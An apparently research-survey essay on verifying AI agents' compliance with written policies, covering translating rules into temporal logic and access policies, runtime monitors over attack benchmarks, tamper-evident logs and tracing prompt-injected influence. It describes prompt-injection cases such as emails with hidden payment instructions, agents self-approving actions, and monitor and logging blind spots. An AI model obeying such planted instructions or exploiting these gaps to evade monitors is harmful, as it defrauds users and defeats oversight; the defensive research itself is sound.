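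In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how far such sanity checks fall short. Their system translates requirements from aerospace, robotics and eleven other fields into linear temporal logic. It verified 86% of its formulas as satisfiable, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. So about two-thirds of the formulas that passed meant something different from the reference. The translator is a small, older model, and current models should do much better than 28%. But any translator could produce formulas that pass these checks and have the wrong meaning, so the gap between the two percentages matters more than the 28% itself.

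### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells autoformalisation as a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. The service translates the policy into a list of typed variables, each with a description in English, and a list of rules in solver syntax. A model uses the descriptions to match phrases to variables. If a policy has separate variables for the invoice date and the payment date, a vague description can lead the model to attach "within 30 days" to the wrong one.

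Researchers at Amazon Web Services describe such an approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). They pair each formal expression in a rule with alternatives in ordinary English, which a person can compare with the source. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) put both the formal and the English versions into a financial agent's prompt as guidance, but do not use them to check its finished answers. Advocates of symbolic checks value formulas because they are independent of the model, and using them only as guidance gives up that independence.

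In Amazon's service, several models translate the chatbot's answer independently. If their translations agree, the solver gives a verdict. If they disagree, the service returns "ambiguous", and the company has to decide what happens to the answer.

Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but this figure applies only when the translation is unambiguous. To interpret it, a customer also needs to know how many answers come back as ambiguous. If 30% did, the service would settle at most about 69% of all answers correctly.

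Agreement among translators is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, different models often made the same mistake. The translators also all use the same policy, so if its author chose the "any approval" reading, they can agree perfectly on what the agent did and the solver will still pass the transfer for C.

### Translating the rule several times

VERIMED applies the same idea to the rules. It has a model translate each requirement five times, with enough randomness for alternative readings to appear. For each pair of formulas, the solver looks for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. Any such situation proves that the formulas differ and shows where.

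Of the 64 haemodialysis requirements, 12 produced more than one formula. Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min. A model then used the solver's examples to rewrite the 12 requirements until all five translations of each one agreed.

That agreement shows only that the model interprets the new wording consistently. The machine's designers should decide whether 200 mL/min belongs in the lower or the upper range, but the rewriting model chose for them. VERIMED shows the rewritten requirement to a user, who can edit it, so the designers can correct the choice if they notice it.

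The number of ambiguous requirements could be too high or too low. Some of the disagreements may come from careless translations of clear sentences. But if a model translated the payments policy five times and wrote the matching formula each time, VERIMED would treat the sentence as clear even though the daily total is also a reasonable reading.

### Translating the formula back

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a model to translate a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a diagnosing model reads all four texts and decides which translation first changed the meaning. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times.

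The team tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law.

| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
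| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was bad at identifying which translation was wrong because it nearly always picked the first one. Most of this bias came from the prompt, which contained instructions to examine the translations in order and stop at the first error.

The test can miss errors because the solver compares the first formula with a translation of that formula's own paraphrase, not with the original sentence. If the first formula drops a word, as happened with "bulk" in VIGIL, a faithful paraphrase will lack it too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect such an omission. A failed round trip is therefore mainly a sign that the rule is hard to translate.

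To test whether this sign is useful, the team had a separate, smaller model compare each original sentence with its paraphrase. It labelled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the round trip had failed, but it also did so for about 15% of the rules that had passed. That share was the same before and after repair, although the number of passing rules rose from 258 to 378 when each model diagnosed its own translations. So the repairs don't seem to have produced agreement by distorting the rules' meaning, although this measure is noisy.

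In a small human check, one of the researchers read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and judged 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed as faithful. The other four each had one detail wrong. If the round trip carried no information about faithfulness, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in five.

Some kinds of text can be translated much more reliably than others. When Hall and Eiers used the method, all 64 haemodialysis requirements came back equivalent before any repair, as did 135 of 144 for a pump that delivers painkillers. Those requirements mostly concern numbers and machine states. In the Texas statutes, 26 rules could not be repaired by any method for at least one of the models. They contained exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", limits that depended on another quantity, or concepts missing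 from the vocabulary. Company policies often look more like the statutes. A payments policy might set a limit of $10,000, or $25,000 for regular suppliers, except in the last week of the quarter.

### From an agent's instructions to permissions

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an agent's prompt, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. A Cedar policy permits or denies each request based on who makes it, the action requested and what the action applies to. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. A program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the text.

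Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and coded 23 of the rules by hand. With those 23 in force, the agents broke none of them. When Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs, their Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones. They take this as evidence that their translation covers much more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules do.

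The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 86. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. MedAgentBench contains no safety policy of its own, so the agents may really have skipped both steps, but someone would have to read a sample of the blocked runs to find out. Some of the other rules that fired came from Hong and colleagues' program code rather than the written policy.

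Mondl and colleagues recognise that developers may switch the protection off if the rules are so strict that an agent can't do its job. Cedar also has no memory of earlier requests, so to apply the payments rule, another program would have to store the approvals and supply them with each transfer.

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, checks that a policy is neither too strict nor too lax. Before a model writes the policy, the system establishes a floor, which is what the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which is the most it may allow. For payments, the floor could contain all transfers up to $10,000, and the ceiling could add larger transfers that have a matching approval. A policy that blocks all transfers would then fail the check because it allows less than the floor.

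A model drafts the conditions behind these limits one sentence at a time, and a reviewer approves each condition. If the document doesn't make clear whether it lists every way to gain access, the reviewer also has to say whether it does. Each condition is linked to its sentence, so if the company changes its mind about one sentence, only the conditions that depend on it need another review.

The team tested AutoCedar on 200 cases with known correct policies. With the model GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and all 197 policies passed its own verification, but 19 of them were wrong. In all 19, the floor or the ceiling contained an error, so the solver checked the policy against the wrong target. In 17 of them, the floor contained requests that the correct policy denies.

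The 178 is probably higher than a company could expect with its own documents. A language model wrote the test descriptions from structured specifications, and the researchers note that this makes them more explicit than real requirements. On the other hand, human reviewers might catch some of the mistakes, but the researchers haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with them.

### How well people check formulas

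People are unreliable reviewers of logic. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of temporal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game. On average, they answered 45% of the questions correctly. They tended to accept the rules they saw, so they did worse when the rules were wrong. They were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

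*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) catalogued mistakes people make with linear temporal logic. One is to think that "p until q" can be true even if q never happens. An auditor could easily write the payments rule as "no large transfer for x until a human approves x". Under the standard meaning of "until", this formula also requires a human to eventually approve every invoice, including fraudulent ones.

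One remedy is to have a language model explain the formula in English. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested whether such explanations can be trusted. They had models explain 587 access policies from Amazon's cloud and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases for reasoning models and in 15.4% to 45.8% for others. When the reasoning models predicted whether a policy would allow a given request, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best of them was Grok 3, from early 2025, so current models may do better. But the explanations sounded alike whether or not the model had understood the policy, so a reviewer couldn't have identified the wrong ones just by reading them.

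The same paper presents PolicySummarizer, which calculates the exact set of requests that a policy allows and expresses it as a text pattern. A language model then simplifies the pattern. PolicySummarizer measures how closely the simplified pattern matches the exact one and discards the simplified pattern if the match falls below a threshold the user sets. In a study of people reviewing policy changes, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task. The gain on the easier sub-tasks may have been smaller. PolicySummarizer describes single requests, while a temporal rule concerns the order of many events.

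For temporal rules, reviewers could look at example runs. A solver can search for a short run on which two formulas give different results, such as the five-step trace above, and someone in finance can say whether step 5 is a breach without reading any logic. Examples also help models. In a test with 65 questions about the haemodialysis machine, VERIMED's final accuracy was 55.4% when a model retried without feedback, 80.0% when it learned which requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it also saw a counterexample. Accuracy here means agreement with the translated rules, so the test can't show that the translation was right. A solver can also compare only formulas that someone has written, so if nobody thinks of adding up the day's transfers, no example will contain a split payment.

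### Open texture

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to expect that some cases will always be missing. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but the people who wrote it couldn't foresee every combination of circumstances and may never have considered an electric toy car. If they didn't, they hadn't decided whether the rule should cover it, so someone has to decide when the case comes up, with the rule's purpose in mind.

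A formula that matches a written rule today can stop matching it when a new kind of case arises. Suppose the company later lets its agent buy gift cards, and the agent settles an invoice with $12,000 worth of them. An employee who knows why the payments rule exists would probably ask for approval, but the formula mentions only transfers, so it allows the purchase. This problem differs from the three readings of the rule, which the company can list and choose between today, and from a vague predicate such as "a warm greeting", which causes trouble with ordinary messages from the first day.

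Even rules about exact numbers leave room for disagreement. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and recorded speeds for a car's hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every measurement above the limit. A speed limit doesn't specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, or how far over the limit a driver can go without getting a ticket.

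Such choices become serious when a formula is used to judge whether a government has followed the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, encode the eligibility rules for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A solver then checks whether the reasons an agency gave for a decision satisfy those rules. They note that when several analysts encode the same area of law by hand, the results tend to be inconsistent. They use a language model to do the encoding, and stress that each term must be linked to the statute it came from. Such a link lets a lawyer find and dispute an interpretation, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. If an exception is encoded too narrowly, the solver will reject a lawful explanation that relies on it.

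### Whose ambiguity is it?

Supporters of formalisation reply that the rule was ambiguous before anyone wrote a formula. One clerk may have added up the day's payments while another looked at each payment separately, without either knowing that they were following different rules. The 52 programmers disagreed because the speed limit left choices open, and police officers make the same choices without writing them down. Hall and Eiers take this view of requirements, and in their system a disagreement between formulas is a useful finding about the text.

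The reply is convincing when someone sees the disagreement and the right person resolves it. It fails when a model silently picks one reading, because the company then has an ambiguous policy and a precise program, both treated as the rule. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe a related dilemma. If a specification is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can compile it and no language model is needed. If it is ambiguous, there is no correct answer to check the model's version against. This overstates the problem, since AutoCedar and VERIMED can turn some ambiguities into questions for a person to answer, though that person must have the authority to decide what the policy means.

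Open texture needs a different treatment, because nobody can answer questions about cases that haven't occurred. A formula can leave room for human judgment. For example, Garg and colleagues' algorithm passes subjective predicates to a person. The payments rule could likewise send any new way of spending money to a manager. This works for gift cards if the checker can recognise them as spending, but the company loses some automation.

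An experiment could determine how much of the problem comes from the wording of the rules and how much from the translation into formulas. Researchers would take policies that companies actually use and have several experts formalise each rule independently with the same vocabulary. A solver would compare the experts' formulas with one another and with those of several language models. If the experts agreed with one another and the models didn't match them, the models' translation would be at fault. If the experts disagreed as often as the models, better models wouldn't help, and the companies would have to rewrite their policies. A second group of experts should choose its own vocabulary, because a shared one hides disagreements like the one about band members. Researchers would then have to compare the two groups' formulas by their verdicts on the same runs.

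For each disagreement between the formulas, the solver would produce a short example run, and the policy's owner would decide whether it follows the policy without seeing the formulas. The researchers should also check a year of real logs against the rival formulas. If the matching and daily-total formulas gave different verdicts on only two payments out of 50,000, the company could settle those two by hand. If they differed on hundreds, the company would have to choose a reading before it could trust any audit.

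## Whether the record of a run contains what the rule needs

Even if the finance department has chosen the matching-approval reading of the payments rule and an engineer has written the right formula, the checker can't apply it unless the log shows who approved which invoice. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues ran approval rules of this kind over public recordings of agent runs and found that the recordings rarely contained the information needed to check the rules.

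### Five general rules on recorded runs

The recordings came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo's runs show agents doing tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office email, with and without planted instructions. STAC has 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge has 571 records of agents, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 labelled safe. The team ran no agents of its own, so the results show what a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

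The team wrote its rules in metric first-order temporal logic. This logic has variables, which the payments rule needs for "every payment x", and time limits such as "once in the past 24 hours". Each of the five rules requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data to someone else
- changing a device or a configuration

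In symbols, the first rule is G ∀a ( destructive(a) → O approved(a) ), which is the payments rule without a threshold.

A script turned each run into events by looking for keywords in the tool names. A name containing "delete" counted as a destructive action, and one containing "confirm" counted as an approval. MonPoly, an existing monitor used unmodified, then checked the STAC events against the rules. For example, one STAC chain consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The script dropped the first two calls and recorded the others as an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly reported nothing. STAC contains only attacks, so MonPoly missed an attack here. The agent itself made the call that counted as an approval. Agent-C's tool for recording a customer's consent has the same weakness.

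| Recordings | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | STAC has none |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

On STAC, the team repeated the check with two other monitors, one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof and one that uses a different method. Both found the same number of violations as MonPoly, so the mistakes almost certainly come from the rules, the keywords or the recordings, not from the logic. The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or leaked private information, which doesn't show up in the tool names.

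### Why the rules shrank to "risky kind of action"

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The condition "once approved" therefore never holds, and "no transfer without approval" has the same effect as "no transfers". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where both the assigned work and the attacks involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

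Better logging wouldn't have helped, because in AgentDojo the user sends one message with the task and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. The alarms on harmless runs are technically correct, since the agent did move money without an approval, but they are false as a sign of harm. The user had asked for the payment in the first message, which the rule doesn't count because it checks only for a later approval.

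STAC's users send 2.6 messages on average, so they could approve an action. A search of those messages finds words that grant permission in 8.1% of the chains, but those words come before the harmful step in only 0.6% of chains. The attacks work by adding that step without going back to the user.

None of the three benchmarks records the time of an event either. The order of calls is enough to check "once before", but checking the daily-total reading of the payments rule requires knowing which transfers fall on the same day. Without times, an auditor also can't check whether an approval has expired. To show that their logic can express such rules, the researchers wrote their own logs. In one, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected an identical export when the consent was 48 hours old. These invented logs don't measure how often real agents act on expired consent, but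 they show that MonPoly can handle timestamps. MonPoly is also fast, processing at least 52,000 events per second.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier, which looks promising for guardrails. But the rules fire on any risky kind of action, so some of these early alarms may have been for a legitimate email or payment that came first.

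### Errors in typing tool names

The keyword script is a small labelling function, and it makes mistakes even though tool names are much simpler than messages. The researchers classified 54 tool names by hand, without looking at the monitoring results. The script's labels matched theirs for 47 of the names (87.0%).

An earlier version of the script treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The word "Slack" contains the same letters, so the script counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. The script also classified a tool that only lists recent transactions as a payment. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

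When the researchers gave all 54 tools their hand-made labels, detection rose to 79.9%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, to 43.9%. Both rose because the script had missed some risky tools, which harmless runs also use. Better labels can't make up for missing approvals. A company that builds its own tools can avoid the labeling problem by declaring what kind of action each tool performs.

### Where the account number came from

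Some recordings do contain information that a more precise rule can use. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls:

| Call | Ordinary run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | The inbox contains a supplier's invoice | The inbox contains a planted instruction to pay a "difference" for March |
| get_transactions | Past payments, including some with the supplier's account number | The same past payments |
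| send_money | Money goes to the supplier's account | Money goes to an account number that appears only in the email |

A checker that looks at the names and order of the calls can't tell these runs apart. The researchers therefore wrote a rule about the payee:

G ∀p ( transfer(p) → O known_payee(p) )

The predicate known_payee(p) is true if the account number has already appeared in a sender or recipient field of the account data. A number in the running text of an email doesn't count. A rule that uses this predicate would catch a case that the payments agent's approval rule misses. If a fraudster changes the bank details on invoice C and the manager approves it without noticing, the transfer has a matching approval but goes to an unknown account.

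With GPT-4o as the agent, replacing the general rule about money with the payee rule lowered the false-alarm rate in the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which fires only if the recipient is missing from the user's contacts, lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

GPT-4o's banking result rests on only 25 harmless runs, in which false alarms fell from 11 to 6. This reduction of 20 percentage points is unusually good, since the median across 22 models was 8 points. In 700 harmless banking runs pooled from different models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms, a reduction of about 11 points. It couldn't have added any, because it fires only on transfers that the general rule already flags.

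The payee rule will still flag the first payment to any new supplier. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm new payees, which would again require a record of approvals. A record can be falsified, but the weakness they tested disappeared when they trusted an account number only if a lookup by the agent had returned it.

### How many alarms are real

Harmful runs are probably rare in an ordinary company, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If b is the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs that the rules flag, and f the false-alarm rate, then:

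share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

If we assume that 50 of 10,000 runs are bad, then at the AgentDojo rates the rules flag about 35 of the 50 bad runs and about 2,915 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 1.2% of the alarms are real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding those 35 runs takes almost 250 hours. The payee rule's rates would raise the share of real alarms to only 1.4%. Even if 500 of the 10,000 runs were bad, only 11% of the general rules' alarms would be real.

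The alarms still carry some information. A reviewer who reads only the flagged runs reads 30% of all runs and finds 70% of the attacks, 2.4 times as many as in a random sample of the same size. The researchers therefore recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block calls.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.35% for half of the alarms to be real, given the assumed base rate and an unchanged detection rate. A tester would need about 850 independent harmless runs with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a rule's rate is below 0.35%, whereas the main AgentDojo test had 123 harmless runs.

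### A benchmark in which users approve actions

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench to find out whether recordings of agents generally lack approvals. τ-bench requires agents to get the customer's confirmation before they change a booking or an order, and its customers send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gives permission in a message before the change. The lack of approvals is therefore a feature of the attack benchmarks, and their designers could correct it.

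Among the 88.7% of runs that contain a change, the share with a recognised approval is about 59%. In the rest of those runs, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the customer may have agreed in words that the keyword search missed, so neither this share nor the previous figure is a compliance rate. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records approvals, so a labeller has to find each one in the conversation and work out which change it covers, since a customer who says "yes" to a new flight hasn't necessarily agreed to a new hotel.

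τ-bench can't show how well the rules detect attacks, because it doesn't label any. The researchers therefore propose a benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

### A record with twelve fields

They also propose twelve fields for each event in a log. For the $18,000 transfer to supplier North for invoice B, the fields could contain the following:

| Field | Possible content | What an auditor could use it for |
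|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 March, 14:05 | Adding up the day's transfers, or checking whether an approval has expired |
| actor | the payments agent | Separating the agent's payments from a clerk's |
| tool, action | send_transfer, payment | Finding the events the rule covers |
| object | invoice B | Matching the payment to its approval |
| recipient | North's account number | Checking whether the payee is known |
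| source | the supplier lookup | Seeing where the account number came from |
| approval_id | the number of the manager's approval | Finding the approval itself |
| session_id | this run's number | Separating this run from earlier ones |
| state_before, state_after | B unpaid, B paid | Catching a second payment of the same invoice |
| trust_domain | the company's supplier database | Separating company data from incoming email |

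The matching-approval formula lets the agent pay an approved invoice twice, and the two state fields would fix this. But the list has no separate field for the amount, and the payments rule needs one.

Some of the fields seem harder to record than Kekatos and colleagues suggest. They reason that the software that runs the agent has all the fields when it calls a tool. But the software learns the state after a payment only once the bank has responded, and somebody has to decide which sources the company trusts. The researchers also point out that a field for approvals stays empty if the agent never gives anyone a chance to approve.

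### When the record can't settle the question

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out more generally what a record must provide before an auditor can defend a verdict. The record must show what the agent did and in what circumstances, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals. It must also contain enough information to check the rule, identify who was responsible, and tell whether anyone has altered the record.

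An auditor needs more than a list of actions. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, the auditor can't reconstruct what happened. If a log records that an agent sent an email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, the auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a second attempt to get around the policy.

For rules that a program can check, Nian and colleagues use the verdicts "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". "Undecidable" means that the record lacks something the rule needs, so waiting won't help, as it might with a monitor's "undecided". They prove that if a rule requires a certain field and none of the relevant events contains it, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, if approval depends on the amount of a transfer, an auditor can't tell from a log of a million transfers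 without amounts whether any of them needed approval.

MonPoly and VIGIL would instead report a violation, because they treat an approval missing from the log as one that was never given. If a manager may have agreed by telephone, "undecidable" is more accurate, but an agent whose approvals never reach the log could then avoid every finding of a violation. The company can solve this by changing the rule to require a recorded approval. A missing record would then be a breach even if a manager had agreed by telephone.

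Even when the log has the right field, an empty entry can mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest that a log could mark when each phase of a run begins and ends. In the payments case, the approval tool could record every request as well as every answer. The auditor could then see that the agent had asked about invoice C and received no reply.

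The team cites Aegis, its own software for checking tool calls before they run, as evidence that good records can be kept with little delay. Aegis records each call's arguments, output, time and policy decision, and signs the record. The whole process, including the policy check, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The team notes that all its evidence comes from tools it built itself, and that it hasn't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

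### Logs that reveal tampering

A dispute over a payment may depend on whether somebody edited the log afterwards. Many systems protect against this with a hash chain. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from some data, and any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls. Each row of the system's log contains the previous row's hash and its own, which the software calculates from the previous hash, the row's number and the row's contents.

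Suppose a clerk changes the manager's recorded answer about invoice C from "refused" to "approved". The row's contents then no longer match its hash. If the clerk recalculates that hash, the next row no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so *aiAuthZ* lets the operator store a copy of the latest hash outside the system, where nobody can overwrite it.

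The system can also erase old message contents for privacy without breaking the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the system made a decision, but can no longer reread the manager's message if someone disputes its meaning.

Hash chains add little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that size, a run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day need about half a terabyte, not counting the full messages.

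However, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The program that runs an agent and calls its tools, known as a harness, usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification every time. The team also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a second model reached the same conclusion.

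Logs can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left some of the model's requested tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model requested several calls at once, the harness refused them and recorded neither the requests nor the refusal. The refused calls never ran, so leaving them out wouldn't affect a rule about completed payments, but an audit of what the agent tried to do would miss them.

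Dai and colleagues recommend keeping a second record outside the harness. Theirs stored all messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files that changed. They altered 66 logs from runs with GPT-5.5, and a mechanical comparison with the second record exposed 64 of the alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. When Claude Sonnet 5 read logs from another set of runs without a second record, it detected only 49% of the altered ones.

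The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. Whoever controls the second record could also falsify it. The company that pays suppliers can check every transfer on its bank statement against the agent's log, because the bank keeps its own record. For approvals, the company needs an approval service that keeps its own records. Neither comparison would expose the forged purchase order from the earlier example, since both records would correctly show that the manager approved the invoice.

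### Logging conventions and legal duties

Logs also need a common format so that one checker can work with different agents. The open-source project OpenTelemetry sets such formats for many kinds of software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for an agent's operations. A span is the timed record of one operation. The conventions provide an identifier for the conversation, and a tool's result carries the same identifier as the call that produced it. A log in this format would supply several of the twelve fields, including the timestamps that the benchmarks lack.

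The conventions for agent spans have no field for approvals, and they make recording messages optional because messages may contain personal data. In τ-bench, every approval is in a message. A company that kept the default settings could therefore have no record of any approval, even if its agent had asked for each one.

The conventions are also still in development. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A checker that looked for the old name would find nothing. If it treated missing information as false, it could report that an agent had used an unapproved provider when it hadn't.

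Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The Act also requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them without changing the text of Article 12. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

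An agent that pays suppliers may not count as high-risk, whereas one that screens job applicants probably would. Even for a high-risk agent, Article 12's general purposes don't explicitly require the log to include an approval number or the origin of an account number. A log could plausibly satisfy the article and still not contain enough information for an auditor to decide whether the agent followed an approval rule.

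### Testing which fields matter

The benchmark that Kekatos and colleagues propose could show how much of the problem comes from incomplete records. Agents would work with users who can approve or refuse each proposed action, some runs would contain attacks, and the log would hold all twelve fields plus the amount. Researchers could then remove one field at a time and measure how many attacks the rules miss and how many harmless runs they flag. They would need thousands of harmless runs, because a few dozen are too few to measure a false-alarm rate below 1%.

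If complete records reduced the false alarm rate to a fraction of a percent, companies would know which fields to log. If the rate stayed high, the problem would be in the rules or the labels, and more detailed logs would mainly take up storage and reduce privacy.

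## Whether data and commands can be followed through an agent

A log can contain every field needed to check a rule and still not show why the agent acted. Suppose a user asks the payments agent to pay whatever is due. The agent reads South's contract, which makes $9,000 payable once South has delivered, and then an email from South with a hidden instruction for AI assistants to pay at once. It sends South $9,000. The amount is below the approval threshold and South is a known supplier, so the transfer breaks no rule. The log lists both documents and the transfer, but an auditor can't tell whether the agent concluded from the contract that the money was due or obeyed the email.

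The payee rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* only traces an account number back to its source, so it doesn't help. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agents, concludes from recent defences that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence, not just from content.

### Comparing pairs of runs

Non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, gives "influence" an exact meaning. An untrusted input doesn't interfere with an agent's actions if changing the input leaves the actions the same. For all trusted inputs t and all untrusted inputs u and u′:

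actions(t, u) = actions(t, u′)

For secrecy, u stands for the secret and "actions" stands for whatever an outsider can see. Two runs that differ only in the secret must look the same from outside.

A single trace shows what the agent did for one value of u. The South payment is harmless if the agent would have paid without the hidden instruction, but the trace doesn't show whether it would have. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) used the term hyperproperties for requirements like non-interference, which concern the whole set of runs that a system can produce. An ordinary property, such as the payments rule, can be checked on each run separately. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, two runs with different actions are enough to refute non-interference, but matching pairs can't prove it while other inputs remain untried.

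Language models sample their outputs, so two runs on the same input can differ. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Each possible series of actions must be as likely under u as under u′.

Full non-interference would be too strict for the payments agent. The agent should pay the amount on the invoice, so a different invoice should produce a different transfer. The company probably wants a supplier's email to set the amount, but not to choose the payee or add a second transfer. Somebody has to decide which kinds of influence to allow, because any usable system must allow some.

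### Running the agent again

An auditor can test whether an input influenced the agent by changing only that input and rerunning the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, lists repeated execution as one way to follow information through an agent, along with tracking variables and asking a model to inspect the trace. For the South payment, the auditor would keep the request and the contract, delete the hidden instruction, and see whether the agent still pays.

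The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the instruction raises the chance of payment from 0% to 90%, a few runs will show it. If it raises the chance from 5% to 10%, the auditor needs about 430 runs with the instruction and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each of 20 documents this way would take about 9,000 runs. All of them would use a simulated bank so that no money moves.

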